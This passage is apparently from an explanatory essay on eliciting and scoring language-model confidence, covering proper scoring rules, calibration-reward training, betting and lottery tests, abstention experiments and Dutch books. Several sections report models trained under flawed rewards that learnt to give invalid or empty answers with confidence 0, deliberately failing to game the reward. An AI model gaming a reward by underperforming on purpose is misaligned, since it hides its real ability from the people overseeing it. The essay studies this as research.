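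Hossain and Okui's theorem still holds, because it concerns agents who maximise their chance of winning. But this evidence shows that experimenters can't assume people do so, even when the experimenters explain the incentives and the arithmetic is easy.

### Scoring a model without telling it

Researchers most often use scoring rules to grade a model's forecasts afterwards. The model never sees its score and its parameters stay the same, so the score gives it no incentive. The rule should still be proper, because an improper rule can score exaggerated forecasts better than accurate ones. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and one model always reports 0.7 while another always reports 1. Their average absolute errors are 0.42 and 0.30, so the overconfident model gets the better score. The Brier score, which is proper, ranks the 0.7 model first, with an average loss of 0.21 against 0.30.

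The Brier rule also rewards a model for distinguishing between cases. A third model might report 0.9 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half, with rain on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. It is as well calibrated as the model that always reports 0.7, but its average Brier loss is lower, at 0.17. A measure of calibration alone would score the two models the same. The usual calibration measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it, with zero as a perfect score.

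A good score shows that a model's reported probabilities are informative, but it doesn't show that the model has a credence. A script that copies a forecaster's probabilities onto a website would get the same score as the forecaster.

### Promising a score in the prompt

An experimenter could instead tell the model in its instructions that she will grade its confidence by the Brier rule. If the model wanted a good score and knew how to get one, this would give it a reason to report its credence. Either condition may fail. The model may place no value on the score, or it may recognise the phrase "Brier score" and imitate the cautious style of people who use it.

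An improper rule would help to test whether a model's reports depend on the score it is promised. A model that maximises that score should report its credence under the Brier rule, but switch to 0 or 1 when told it will be graded by absolute error. If it reports 0.8 under both, the promise probably doesn't determine the figure. If it switches, its Brier report is better evidence of a credence, because the model has shown that it responds to the incentive on which the proof depends.

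Asking a model to think about its uncertainty has a small effect on its calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to answer correctly, then told it to analyse what might be wrong with its answers before giving a confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and from 0.46 to 0.39 on six other question sets. The instruction didn't offer the model a score, so the result doesn't show the effect of promising one, but it suggests that prompt wording is a weak way to correct overconfidence.

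### Training on the score

Using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning is a more powerful option, because it doesn't require the model to want anything.

The p in the proofs means something different when a scoring rule is used to train a model. When an experimenter pays a person according to the rule, p is the person's credence, because she chooses the report she expects to score best. In training, the score depends on actual outcomes, so p is the share of correct answers among the cases the model treats alike. A model that could tell all its right answers from its wrong ones would score best by reporting 1 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones.

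Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checked the answer and gave a reward of

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − Brier loss

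So a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The model produced 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely. (A further reward encouraged the model to keep to the required format.)

It isn't obvious that this reward is safe. The model could avoid any Brier loss by giving an absurd answer with confidence 0, so it might learn to fail on purpose. The expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right shows why failing doesn't pay:

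p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

Whichever answer the model gives, it does best by setting q = p, which scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, and a deliberate mistake scores 0.

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewarded only correctness.

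| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions its calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness but still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

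The correctness-only model gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.85, and it happened to get about 90% of the questions right on CommonsenseQA, one of the six other sets. It therefore looked well calibrated there, but a low calibration error on a single set of questions can be luck.

### When wrong answers pay

The logarithmic rule is also proper, but putting it in place of the Brier loss can ruin the reward. With an honest report, the expected reward becomes

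p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, the expected reward is about −0.31. The model does better by giving an answer that is surely wrong and reporting confidence 0, which scores 0. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues identify the reason. When credences are reported honestly, a likelier answer always earns at least as much expected reward as a less likely one only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the extra loss for being right rather than wrong after reporting p, never exceeds the bonus for correctness. With the Brier loss this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. With the logarithmic loss it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which is 2.2 at p = 0.1 and has no upper limit.

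They produced this failure in a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic rule learnt to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier rule got 34.4% of its predictions right, compared with 20% for blind guessing. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not fail this way, and reached 59.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.07. The derivation shows which behaviour gets the most reward, but a given training run may never produce it.

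### Rewarding confidence alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic rule without this risk, because their training doesn't touch the answers. They gave trivia questions to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. In each round of training:

1. The model answers the question, and the software fixes that answer.
2. The model reads the question and its own answer, and outputs a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence.
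3. A program marks the answer right if its words overlap enough with a reference answer.
4. The model earns the logarithm of its confidence, converted to a probability, if the answer was right, and the logarithm of 1 minus that probability if it was wrong. The software keeps the probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty is never infinite.
5. The training algorithm uses this reward to adjust how the model produces the confidence, and treats the answer as given.

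The model can't gain by answering badly, because its answer is already fixed when the reward applies. Before training, it mostly reported a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. After training, its accuracy was still 63.1%, but its calibration error on TriviaQA had fallen from 0.35 to 0.02. The AUROC of its confidence, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, had risen from 0.59 to 0.86.

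The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA it barely changed (0.28 to 0.29), though the model became somewhat better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Training that rewards only calibration must hold the answer fixed. Damani and colleagues also tried a version in which the Brier loss was the only reward and applied to the entire response. Accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero because the model learnt to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

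### A comparison of rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which rewards make honest effort pay. They let a right answer with confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one earn g(c). For honesty to be best, a small change in confidence at c = p must leave the expected reward unchanged:

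p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0

Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two rewards change as confidence rises. At a confidence of 0.7, for example, a small increase in confidence must raise the reward for being right by 3 units for every 7 units by which it lowers the reward for being wrong. Also, f must never fall as confidence rises, and g must never rise.

These conditions ensure an honest report. To stop the model from giving wrong answers on purpose, a designer needs only to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one near zero confidence. This is enough because, under the other conditions, the advantage of being right never shrinks as confidence rises. RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the designer doubles the weight on the Brier loss, the reward fails, because a right answer with confidence 0 earns 1 − 2 = −1 and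 a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic version also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0.

Tan and colleagues then trained small models with a range of rewards. For Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, accuracy depended on the difficulty of the question:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
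| Correctness − Brier loss (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The pattern fits the theory. With the doubled Brier loss, a deliberate mistake has a lower expected loss than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic loss, the break-even point is about 65%. Answers to hard questions fall below these thresholds more often, and hard questions showed the largest proportional losses. Some models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0 instead of guessing. That is arguably honest, but a user would often prefer a best guess with a confidence of 0.3.

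Both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier loss did no visible harm on an easier set. Even a reward that meets all the conditions cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in the difficult set.

That reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues also found that strictly proper rewards can share a best report but penalize errors differently, as this one shows. If p is 0.7, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 under RLCR lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with reporting 0.7. Under this reward, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 by 0.05, so the penalty for the overconfident report is nearly three times as large. Tan and colleagues ordered their rewards from most lenient towards overconfidence to most severe, and the resulting models generally became less overconfident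 in that order.

The choice among proper rules matters in practice, even though a perfect maximiser would in theory report the same figure under all of them. A model that has learnt imperfectly will tend to err in whichever direction the rule penalises less, so its stated confidence will partly reflect the designer's choice of penalty.

### Scoring several answers, or the probabilities themselves

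A single confidence figure gives little information about the alternatives that the model rejected. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RLCR, trains a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, and averages the Brier losses. Given a patient's symptoms, for instance, the model proposed tuberculosis with confidence 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.30 each. When only one answer can be right, a separate reward for correct formatting keeps the total from exceeding 1, so these confidences may be consistent with one another only because training enforced it.

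Developers can also apply the rules to a model's output probabilities instead of its reports about itself. The first phase of training already does this, typically by minimising the logarithmic loss on the next token, which rewards accurate probabilities for tokens rather than claims. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, come closer to scoring claims. They give a model a question with a fixed list of options and train its probabilities for those options on the sum of the Brier and logarithmic losses. Their model runs its layers up to eight times before answering, and they read its probabilities after each pass. Calibration improved until the third pass. After that, most answers had settled, but the model's confidence kept rising, even though every pass had been trained on proper rules.

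### Reports and credences after training

Training on a score clearly shapes what a model reports, but the new report may not reveal a credence the model already had. Bani-Harouni and colleagues think that the model's internal state already contained information about whether its answers were right, and that training taught the model to express it. Some evidence for this comes from a probe that read the internal activity directly and predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82, not far below the 0.86 of the trained reports. But the experiments with planted errors showed that information a probe can read need not be a credence.

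Training with a proper scoring rule also rewards a model for matching its reports to how often it is right, which may differ from its credence. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in each of its answers about rivers, but only 60% of them are right. If it can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, training will push its reports towards 0.6. This makes the reports more useful but, unless its credence also changes, less sincere. By contrast, a person with credence 0.9 who is paid by the Brier rule for a single forecast would report 0.9, because she would expect that to score best.

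Training might change the credence too. RLCR adjusts the answers and the confidence together, and may alter the internal states behind both. Hofweber and colleagues argue that rewarding truth can turn a model's internal states into beliefs, so a reward like RLCR's could in principle help create credences. Rewarding Doubt is less likely to do this, because its reward applies only to the confidence figure.

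To find out, researchers would have to look at behaviour that the reward didn't cover. If training has lowered the model's credence about rivers to 0.6, the model should also be more willing to look up an answer about a river, or to turn down a bet on it at odds that it used to accept. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from the trained model and held a vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. This was right more often than a simple majority vote. But the researchers did the weighting themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the confidence figures guide the model's own choices.

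## Bets and lotteries: inferring confidence from the odds a model accepts

Whether an agent should take a bet depends on its credence. An experimenter can therefore offer a model bets at different odds and infer its confidence from its choices, without asking it for a number. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this method in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently soon after.

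### The betting quotient

Suppose the walker can bet on rain. She loses $1 if it stays dry and gains $3 if it rains, so the total stake is $4, made up of her dollar and the other side's three. If she finds this bet exactly fair, and would as happily take either side, her betting quotient for rain is the share of the stake that she risks, 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. De Finetti identified her degree of belief with this number. (He also argued that a clever opponent can take money for certain from anyone whose quotients break the laws of probability.)

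The same reasoning gives a decision threshold for any bet. If an agent with credence p can win r or lose 1, its expected gain is

p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1

A bet that gains r points for every point risked has a positive expected value when the probability p of being right is greater than 1/(r + 1). Experimenters often fix the gain at 1 and vary the loss. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, then r = 1/λ, and the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

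| Gain for each 1 risked | Loss for each 1 gained (λ) | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% |

A single choice gives only an upper or lower bound on a model's credence. If a model bets on a claim at 3 to 1 odds but refuses at even odds, its credence lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Offering bets at intermediate odds would narrow the range.

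### Where the inference fails

Inferring confidence from accepted odds assumes that the agent values a payoff in proportion to its size. Ramsey thought the method basically sound but inexact, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty and because some people enjoy or dislike betting. He added that the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion.

Risk aversion causes larger errors in the inferred credence as the stake grows. Suppose someone has $100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. For a bet at even odds, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, but her real threshold is 0.501 if she stakes $1, 0.57 if she stakes $50 and 0.71 if she stakes everything. An observer who saw her refuse the largest bet would conclude that her credence was at most 0.5, when it could be 0.7. Small stakes reduce this error, but they also give her little reason to think carefully.

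A dislike of gambling raises the threshold even when stakes are small. If taking any bet feels to an agent like losing an extra d, the threshold becomes (1 + d)/(r + 1). At even odds, with d at 0.2, the agent needs a credence of 0.6. A chatbot might refuse every bet because its developers trained it to discourage gambling, and we could then infer nothing about its credences from its refusals.

The payoffs may also have no effect on the model's choices. Experimenters usually offer points or imaginary dollars, and *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) set up a fictional prediction market with its own currency for language models. If a model gives such payoffs no weight, its choice will depend on something else, such as a habit of always giving an answer.

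### Comparing a bet with a lottery

A different choice avoids most of these problems. The experimenter offers the walker one of two tickets for the same prize. The first wins if it rains. The second wins with a known chance x, for example if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which a share x of the balls are red. Let a be the utility of the prize and b the utility of nothing. With credence p in rain, the expected utilities are

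rain ticket: p × a + (1 − p) × b

urn ticket: x × a + (1 − x) × b

The rain ticket is better by (p − x)(a − b). So if she wants the prize, she should choose the rain ticket when x is below p and the urn ticket when x is above it. The value of x at which she switches is her credence, however valuable the prize is. Risk aversion doesn't affect this value because only two outcomes are possible, and a general dislike of gambling doesn't affect it because both tickets are gambles.

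She must still want the prize, and want it equally whether or not it rains. If winning adds g₁ to her utility when it rains and g₂ when it doesn't, she switches at

x = p × g₁ ÷ [p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₂]

The farmer who needs money twice as much in dry weather, and has credence 0.7 in rain, therefore switches at 0.54. That is also her best report under the binarised scoring rule, which has the same weakness. Bets could mismeasure a language model's confidence in its own answers in a similar way. If points mattered three times as much to the model after a mistake, a credence of 0.9 in its answer would be measured as 0.75.

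The comparison also assumes that the agent believes the stated chance and does not prefer known chances to uncertain ones. Many people do have this preference, so they would switch to the urn too early.

To get a single figure, the experimenter can ask for the switching point s before drawing x at random, then hand over the urn ticket if x is above s and the rain ticket otherwise. The walker's overall chance of winning is

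½ + p²/2 − (s − p)²/2

Her chance of winning is highest when the probability she names, s, equals her credence, p, so the lottery comparison is a proper scoring rule. It also has the weak incentives that troubled Danz and colleagues' students. If her credence is 0.8, naming 0.7 lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

The experiments below use plain bets, penalties and paid tasks instead. If a model's choices don't match its stated confidence, that statement may be wrong, the model may have unusual preferences, or it may fail to work out which choice its credence supports.

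### Bets against the market

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models $100 of imaginary capital to bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The researchers recorded each model's confidence in an event, both as a stated number and from its output probabilities. They then showed the model a market probability m and asked it to bet to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility.

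Under linear utility, an agent whose credence p is above m should bet everything on "yes". Under logarithmic utility, it should bet a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of its capital, a formula known as the Kelly criterion. For example, if p is 0.5 and m is 0.25, it should bet a third of its capital.

Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could do this for a fair coin that the market had mispriced. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral always chose the right side and made only moderate errors in the amount, while Gemma chose the wrong side in two cases out of four. (The prompt for logarithmic utility contained a mistake: one of its examples recommended a bet of $13.30 where the Kelly criterion gives $40.)

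On the real questions, the models often bet against their recorded confidence. Each model backed the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models backed the other side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best amount, on average, than a bet of zero would have been.

An inability to apply the rule probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o and the Gemini models, given how they bet on the coin. Risk aversion doesn't explain it either, because a cautious bettor should stake less, not change sides. The models also mostly chose the same side under both utility functions, so they weren't betting at random.

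The recorded confidence is therefore the most likely source of the mismatch. The betting prompt showed the market's probability and the confidence prompt did not, so the model may have based its bet on a new estimate. But a forecaster who starts at 0.8, learns that the market gives 0.6 and moves to 0.7 should still bet on "yes". She has no reason to prefer either side only if she moves all the way to 0.6, and the prompt required a bet anyway. The betting prompt also let the model reason, whereas the prompt for output probabilities required a single-letter answer. Researchers could compare each bet with any estimate the model writes down while deciding how to bet. If the bets match those estimates, the model is applying the betting rule to a credence that changes between prompts.

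Pal and colleagues think that unstable confidence and poor methods of measuring confidence both contribute. They leave open whether a model has any fixed internal confidence that it relies on.

### Searching for an answer and standing by it

Pal and colleagues also studied choices without explicit odds. They asked the models 400 trivia questions, then asked them again with the option of using a search tool that would reliably give the right answer. The prompt told the models to search only if they were unsure. "Unsure" doesn't specify a threshold, so the researchers measured only whether each model searched less often as its confidence rose. They scored this with a rank correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 means every rise in confidence goes with less searching. Most scores were positive but well below +1, and some were near zero.

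In another test, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether the model changed it. An agent should be more willing to change answers it is less confident in. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on this test and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44. Across all the experiments, how well calibrated a model was correlated only weakly with how consistently it acted (0.17 on average). This is a good reason not to infer that a model's measured confidence guides its behaviour just because it is well calibrated.

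These measures don't require assuming particular utilities, because they depend only on the direction in which behaviour changes as confidence rises. But they can't recover a credence. A model whose rate of searching fell steadily from 100% to 60% as its confidence rose would score +1, and so would a model whose rate fell steadily from 40% to 0%.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A more direct test is to change the payoffs and see whether the model's threshold moves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either abstain for 0 points or answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing λ points if wrong. They varied λ up to 100 and tested the models on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

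The models kept answering almost everything. Their choices matched their stated confidence well at penalties up to 5, but this means little, because a model that always answers will look consistent whenever the threshold is low. The mismatch appeared at penalties of 10 and above, where an agent needs a credence of at least 91% to answer. Some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam at these high penalties were:

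| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit stated confidence | Scaled score, model's own choices | Scaled score, threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced each model's decision with a rule that abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. All four models would have lost far fewer points this way, so their stated confidence contained information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

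Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the strategic agency to turn uncertainty into good decisions, but the choices alone also fit other explanations. A model that wanted points and answered almost everything at a penalty of 100 might have credence above 99% in almost every answer while reporting much lower confidence. Such high credence would be extreme on an exam that these models mostly fail, but their choices don't rule it out.

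The models may also value answering for its own sake. If giving an answer is worth b points to a model, whether or not the answer is correct, its threshold for answering falls to (λ − b)/(1 + λ). At a penalty of 100, a model with credence 0.5 would answer only if b were at least 49.5. Valuing an answer that highly would be strange for an agent that cares about points, but not for one that was trained to be helpful and hardly cares about them.

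A coin toss would help separate these explanations, as it did for Pal and colleagues. If a model guesses "heads" at a penalty of 100 when it could abstain, the reason can't be that it is 99% sure of heads. The experimenter could then ask it which option has the higher expected score. A model that answers this question correctly and still guesses can probably apply the scoring rule but isn't trying to maximize its score.

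The stated confidence also hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose. If the ratings partly reflected a reluctance to be wrong, they should have fallen. But the penalty didn't affect the models' decisions either, so the models may have ignored it. In that case, the steady ratings are weak evidence that they are free of preferences.

### Letting the evaluator place the bets

Even if a model uses its confidence badly, an evaluator can measure how useful that confidence would be to someone who applied the rule properly. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) do this in *BAS* with their Behavioral Alignment Score. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, they imagine a user who gains 1 from relying on a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) from relying on a wrong one. This user should rely on an answer exactly when its chance of being right is at least t. The user relies on it whenever the model's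 stated confidence s is at least t, and the score averages the user's payoffs over all thresholds.

A right answer therefore scores s, because the user gains 1 at every threshold from 0 to s. A wrong answer scores the sum of the losses over the same range:

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer with confidence 0.95 scores about −2.0, and one with confidence 0.99 scores about −3.6. Tan and colleagues used the same scoring formula as a reward in their experiments, and it penalised overconfidence more heavily than RLCR did. The derivation shows that a proper scoring rule can be an average over many bets at different odds.

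Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1. A user who ignored the models would have scored 0. All twelve models scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions, but all scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini.

The measure can detect errors that calibration misses. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised its score to −0.25, with little change in accuracy.

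The evaluator makes every decision here, so a low score can't show that a model has odd preferences or fails to apply the rule. It doesn't show insincerity either, since a model can be sincerely confident and wrong.

### Paid tasks at even odds

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found much closer agreement between confidence and choice. The researchers told models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to act as software contractors and maximise profit. A contract paid $1 if the model's code passed every test and cost it $1 if the code failed. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier results in its context window, and the researchers ran 512 such sequences. They chose the tasks so that half were within the models' ability, so a model that accepted every contract had an expected profit of zero.

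For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far, and found the stated chance that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The models still often chose badly because they were overconfident, and kept predicting success more than half the time after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learnt to accept only about half the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing.

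The researchers then used the thresholds to estimate utilities. At its threshold p, a model with profit w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If the threshold is 0.6, for example, losing a dollar must lower the model's utility 1.5 times as much as gaining one raises it. This method classified all the models as risk-averse.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions are approximately rational given the models' own estimates. Part of their evidence is that the fitted utilities always rise with profit, but their method guarantees this. When rearranged, the equation gives the value of the next dollar as (1 − p)/p times the value of the last one, which is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1. Their conclusion therefore depends on the decisions following a threshold at all, which is weaker evidence for a model that accepts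 nearly everything.

The models' apparent risk aversion is also open to doubt. A model that accepts contracts only when it reports at least an 80% chance of success may report its credence accurately and be risk-averse, or it may be risk-neutral and report 80% when its credence is 50%. The second explanation is plausible for models whose reports were consistently too high. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract unless they were confident, which could raise the threshold even for a risk-neutral model. Offering a choice between $1 if the code passes and $1 with a known probability x would help to settle this, because risk aversion wouldn't affect the choice.

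Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision in a single reply, with the estimate first. A model that has just written "80%" may be more likely to write "yes", whether or not it had that credence beforehand. Pal and colleagues recorded confidence and bets separately, which may partly explain why they found so much less agreement. Another difference is that Barkan and colleagues' contracts always had the same payoffs. A model with a fixed habit of accepting whenever its estimate was above 70% would look rational in their experiment but would fail Wang and colleagues' test as soon as the penalty rose.

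### Abstaining without any payoffs

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for such habitual thresholds by offering no payoffs at all. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, first without a chance to abstain and then with one. They measured confidence in the first round, mainly from the output probability of the chosen answer, after rescaling it to improve calibration. (They left out a Llama model that abstained only 4% of the time.)

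GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or wording did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. If this figure is its credence, GPT-4o behaved as though a wrong answer was about 3.3 times as bad as a right one was good (0.77 ÷ 0.23). The researchers can infer this preference from the measured confidence only if they trust the measurement.

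The threshold was soft, and GPT-4o didn't use it efficiently. It got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only the questions where it was most confident should have raised accuracy much further. The prompt may partly explain this. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, so a model could abstain because it suspected a trick.

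Kumaran and colleagues also tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how its internal activity differed between questions where it was highly confident and questions where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while Gemma answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they pushed its confidence down as far as possible, and on 7.0% when they pushed it up.

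This is strong evidence that something in the model's internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain. The direction they found was therefore partly a direction towards or away from abstaining, so it predictably changed how often Gemma abstained. Kumaran's study of commitment is less open to this objection because it took its direction from the model's confidence ratings.

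A later study, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov, 2026), reports much better use of confidence. It gave four models that can process images three perceptual tasks and one memory task. When the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers nearly optimally, and the answers they gave were almost always right. Confidence may be easier to use in perceptual tasks than in hard exams.

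In the last phase of the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a confidence threshold, T. They told each model to rate its confidence silently, answer if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise abstain and ask a better-informed model for advice. Both the threshold and the model's confidence from the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained. With the original prompt, however, Gemma's behavior barely changed until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's result depends partly on their choice of wording.

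Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, and they hardly responded to it. Models that can follow a stated threshold of 91% but keep answering when a mistake loses ten points may be failing to derive the threshold from the payoffs, or they may follow instructions readily but give points little weight. The two experiments used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Someone could run both prompts on the same model, and add a third that gives both the penalty and the threshold it implies. If the model abstains correctly only when the threshold is stated, its earlier mistakes reflect its grasp of the decision rule and are weak evidence about its credence.

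## Dutch books: testing whether a model's probabilities fit together

An experimenter can check whether the probabilities a model gives for several claims are consistent without knowing its credence in any of them. She treats each probability as the price of a bet and looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair at the model's prices but together lose money whatever happens. The model doesn't have to place any of these bets, so its attitude to gambling can't affect the result.

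### A guaranteed loss

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5. If these are its betting quotients, it should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if A happens, and $0.50 for one that returns $1 if A doesn't. A bookmaker who sells the model both tickets collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket will win, so he pays out $1 and keeps $0.10 either way.

If the two probabilities added up to 0.9, he would buy both tickets from the model instead, paying $0.90 for a guaranteed $1. He can't profit from either strategy if the probabilities add up to exactly 1.

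De Finetti proved more generally that, for any finite set of events, there is a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's probabilities break the laws of probability. There is a short proof that coherent probabilities, meaning those that obey the laws, rule out a Dutch book. Every bet at prices set by coherent probabilities has an expected payoff of zero according to those same probabilities, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected payoff, so none exists.

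The bookmaker needs to know only that exactly one of the tickets will win, not whether A will happen. A researcher can therefore look for a Dutch book straight away, even in forecasts about the distant future, but she can't work out a forecaster's Brier score until she learns what happened.

### The largest guaranteed profit

When events overlap in complicated ways, a Dutch book may require an unusual mix of bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a computer to find the best one. Their basic procedure has four steps:

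1. Choose a stock and a date, and show the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company.
2. Divide the next day's return, z, into four ranges on the same scale: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The ranges and their combinations give 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one.
3. Ask the model for the probability of each event to four decimal places, using a separate session each time so that it can't see its other answers.
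4. Find the bets that guarantee the largest profit against those 14 probabilities.

For the last step, let p(i) be the model's probability for event i, and let M(i, j) be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker puts a stake b(i) on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. His profit in outcome j is

b(1) × [M(1, j) − p(1)] + … + b(n) × [M(n, j) − p(n)]

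He chooses the stakes that maximize his smallest profit across all outcomes. The sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1, since otherwise he could multiply any sure profit without limit. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

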